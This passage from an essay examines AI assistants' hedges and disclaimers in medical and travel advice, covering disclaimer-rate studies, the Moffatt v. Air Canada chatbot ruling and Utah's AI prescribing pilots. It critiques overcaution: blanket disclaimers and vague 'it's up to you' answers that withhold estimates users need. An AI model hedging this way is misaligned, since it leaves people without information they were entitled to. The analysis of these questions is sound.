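Sharma and her colleagues also report that the rate of disclaimers in answers to questions about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, still gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Counting each model and type of image equally, the four models average about 10%.

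The researchers didn't count "I suggest you consult your physician" as a disclaimer, so the models may have kept referring people to doctors. They also used the models through developers' interfaces, where they wouldn't have seen a standing notice that a company displays beside its chat box.

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous and want disclaimers in every medical answer. This probably wouldn't help much, because patients can't use a disclaimer that comes with every answer to identify the wrong ones. The disclaimers on images did give patients some information, because models included them more often for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. But a patient with a suspicious mammogram would learn more from "This looks suspicious, so get an appointment this week" than from "I am not a doctor."

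### Whether a disclaimer limits liability

A developer can also put a disclaimer in its terms of use, where it may affect who has to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early ruling on chatbot advice, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, did not settle how much such terms help.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications after travel.

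Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal rejected this, since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's message had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

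The chatbot hadn't hedged, so the ruling doesn't show what a hedge would have changed. Moffatt had to prove, among other things, that the information was misleading and that relying on it was reasonable. A specific warning, such as "I'm not sure this applies after you've flown, so check before you book", might have weakened both points. It would also have helped Moffatt, who said they wouldn't have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full price.

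The tribunal also did not decide whether a disclaimer in a contract would have protected Air Canada. The airline relied on its contract terms but never supplied the relevant ones, so that defence failed for lack of evidence. Moffatt was the airline's customer. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant about Air Canada's fares has a different relationship with the company that runs the assistant, and a court might treat a claim against that company differently.

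### An AI that has to prescribe

An AI that issues a prescription has to choose a specific treatment, not just suggest that the patient consider one. In October 2026 the US state of Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments. The app examines photographs of the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It handles mild and moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

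In the pilot, doctors take part in the first 100 prescriptions. The AI then issues prescriptions alone, and doctors review each one afterwards until the 500th, then only a sample. A referral in the pilot differs from an assistant's "see a professional" because there is a procedure for cases the AI can't handle, and the company has to arrange the checks.

The checks are better at finding common errors than rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake in one prescription out of 1,000, the first 100 prescriptions would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such mistake, and the first 500 would have a 39% chance. A review after the fact also comes too late to stop the patient from receiving the wrong cream, though it can protect later patients.

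Nolla is more accountable for its errors than most developers are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Patients who suffer physical harm keep their legal remedies, except where the agreement relaxes the law.

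A harmed patient would still have to bring a claim and win it. The ban on disclaimers also doesn't mention purely financial losses, so a similar clause for travel advice might not help someone who had to buy a new ticket.

Liability is less clear in an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports health-law professor Michelle Mello's concern that Doctronic's terms disclaim liability for harm. But the company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK, "we will take the risk". In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said it was unclear whether the company would be responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is, mostly because nobody had yet asked the courts.

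Because Doctronic's system has to recommend something, doctors can count how often they disagree with it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That is six or seven disagreements per 100 requests. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases overall.

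Doctronic had earlier claimed that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). The two measures may differ, and the pilot was small. But outsiders can at least compare the claim with a result, which they couldn't do if the system had told every patient to "consider discussing a renewal".

Commitment hasn't ended the dispute over safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* reports that Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to close the Doctronic pilot, and that the state kept it going. Both pilots also cover narrow tasks, acne creams and routine renewals, with established guidelines that an assistant doesn't have when someone asks whether to leave a partner.

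### Whether hedges protect the developer

The accusation that hedges are there to protect the developer is about both their effect and the motive behind them. A hedge could reduce a developer's liability even if nobody intended it to, and a developer could encourage hedging for legal reasons but gain nothing from it.

The evidence that hedging protects the adviser is weak. The Air Canada ruling didn't test a hedge or a disclaimer, and the experiments on failed forecasts measured reputation, not liability. In those experiments, advisers whose forecasts failed lost more reputation if they had said "unlikely" than if they had given a number.

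Evidence of motive is even harder to find. A sonographer can explain why a report is vague, but an assistant's explanation of its own hedge would be another generated answer. Any motive would belong to the people who wrote the developer's policies and chose what to reward in training, and their internal instructions would be the best evidence of it. The regulated-advice clause and models' tendency to refer users to formal channels are consistent with a legal motive, but also with a wish to keep users safe.

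Some evidence counts against the charge that developers use disclaimers for legal protection. A developer that relied on disclaimers in its answers for this purpose would hardly have let them fall to about 1%, although it might rely on its terms of use instead. Across all the models that Sharma and colleagues tested, disclaimers were most common on questions about symptoms and their treatment, at 14.1%, and rarest on questions about medication safety and drug interactions, at 2.5%, even though questions about drug interactions seem at least as risky for a developer as those about symptoms.

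Developers also have a commercial reason to make their assistants hedge less. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people often take confidence as a sign of expertise, and that this backfires once they learn how accurate the speaker was. Users often never learn how accurate an assistant was, so a developer's self-interest could produce too few hedges as easily as too many.

Researchers could test whether hedging has a legal motive by comparing questions that a model answers equally well and that involve similar harm, but that expose its developer to different legal risks. More hedging where the legal risk is higher would support such a motive. Researchers could also check whether assistants hedge differently on the same questions after a change in the law, such as a wider version of Utah's ban on liability disclaimers.

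Defenders of hedging also reply that the user is often the only one who knows the stakes. An assistant that doesn't know the traveller is on the way to a wedding has good reason to leave the choice of flight to them, and the traveller can't fairly blame it for doing so.

This reply is a better reason to hedge a recommendation than to hedge an estimate. The radiologists who write "may consider" leave the treatment to the doctor who knows the patient, but they still have to report what the scan shows. The traveller knows about the wedding but probably doesn't know how often people miss a fifty-minute connection. If the assistant has a usable estimate and says only "It's up to you", it withholds the information the traveller needed from it.
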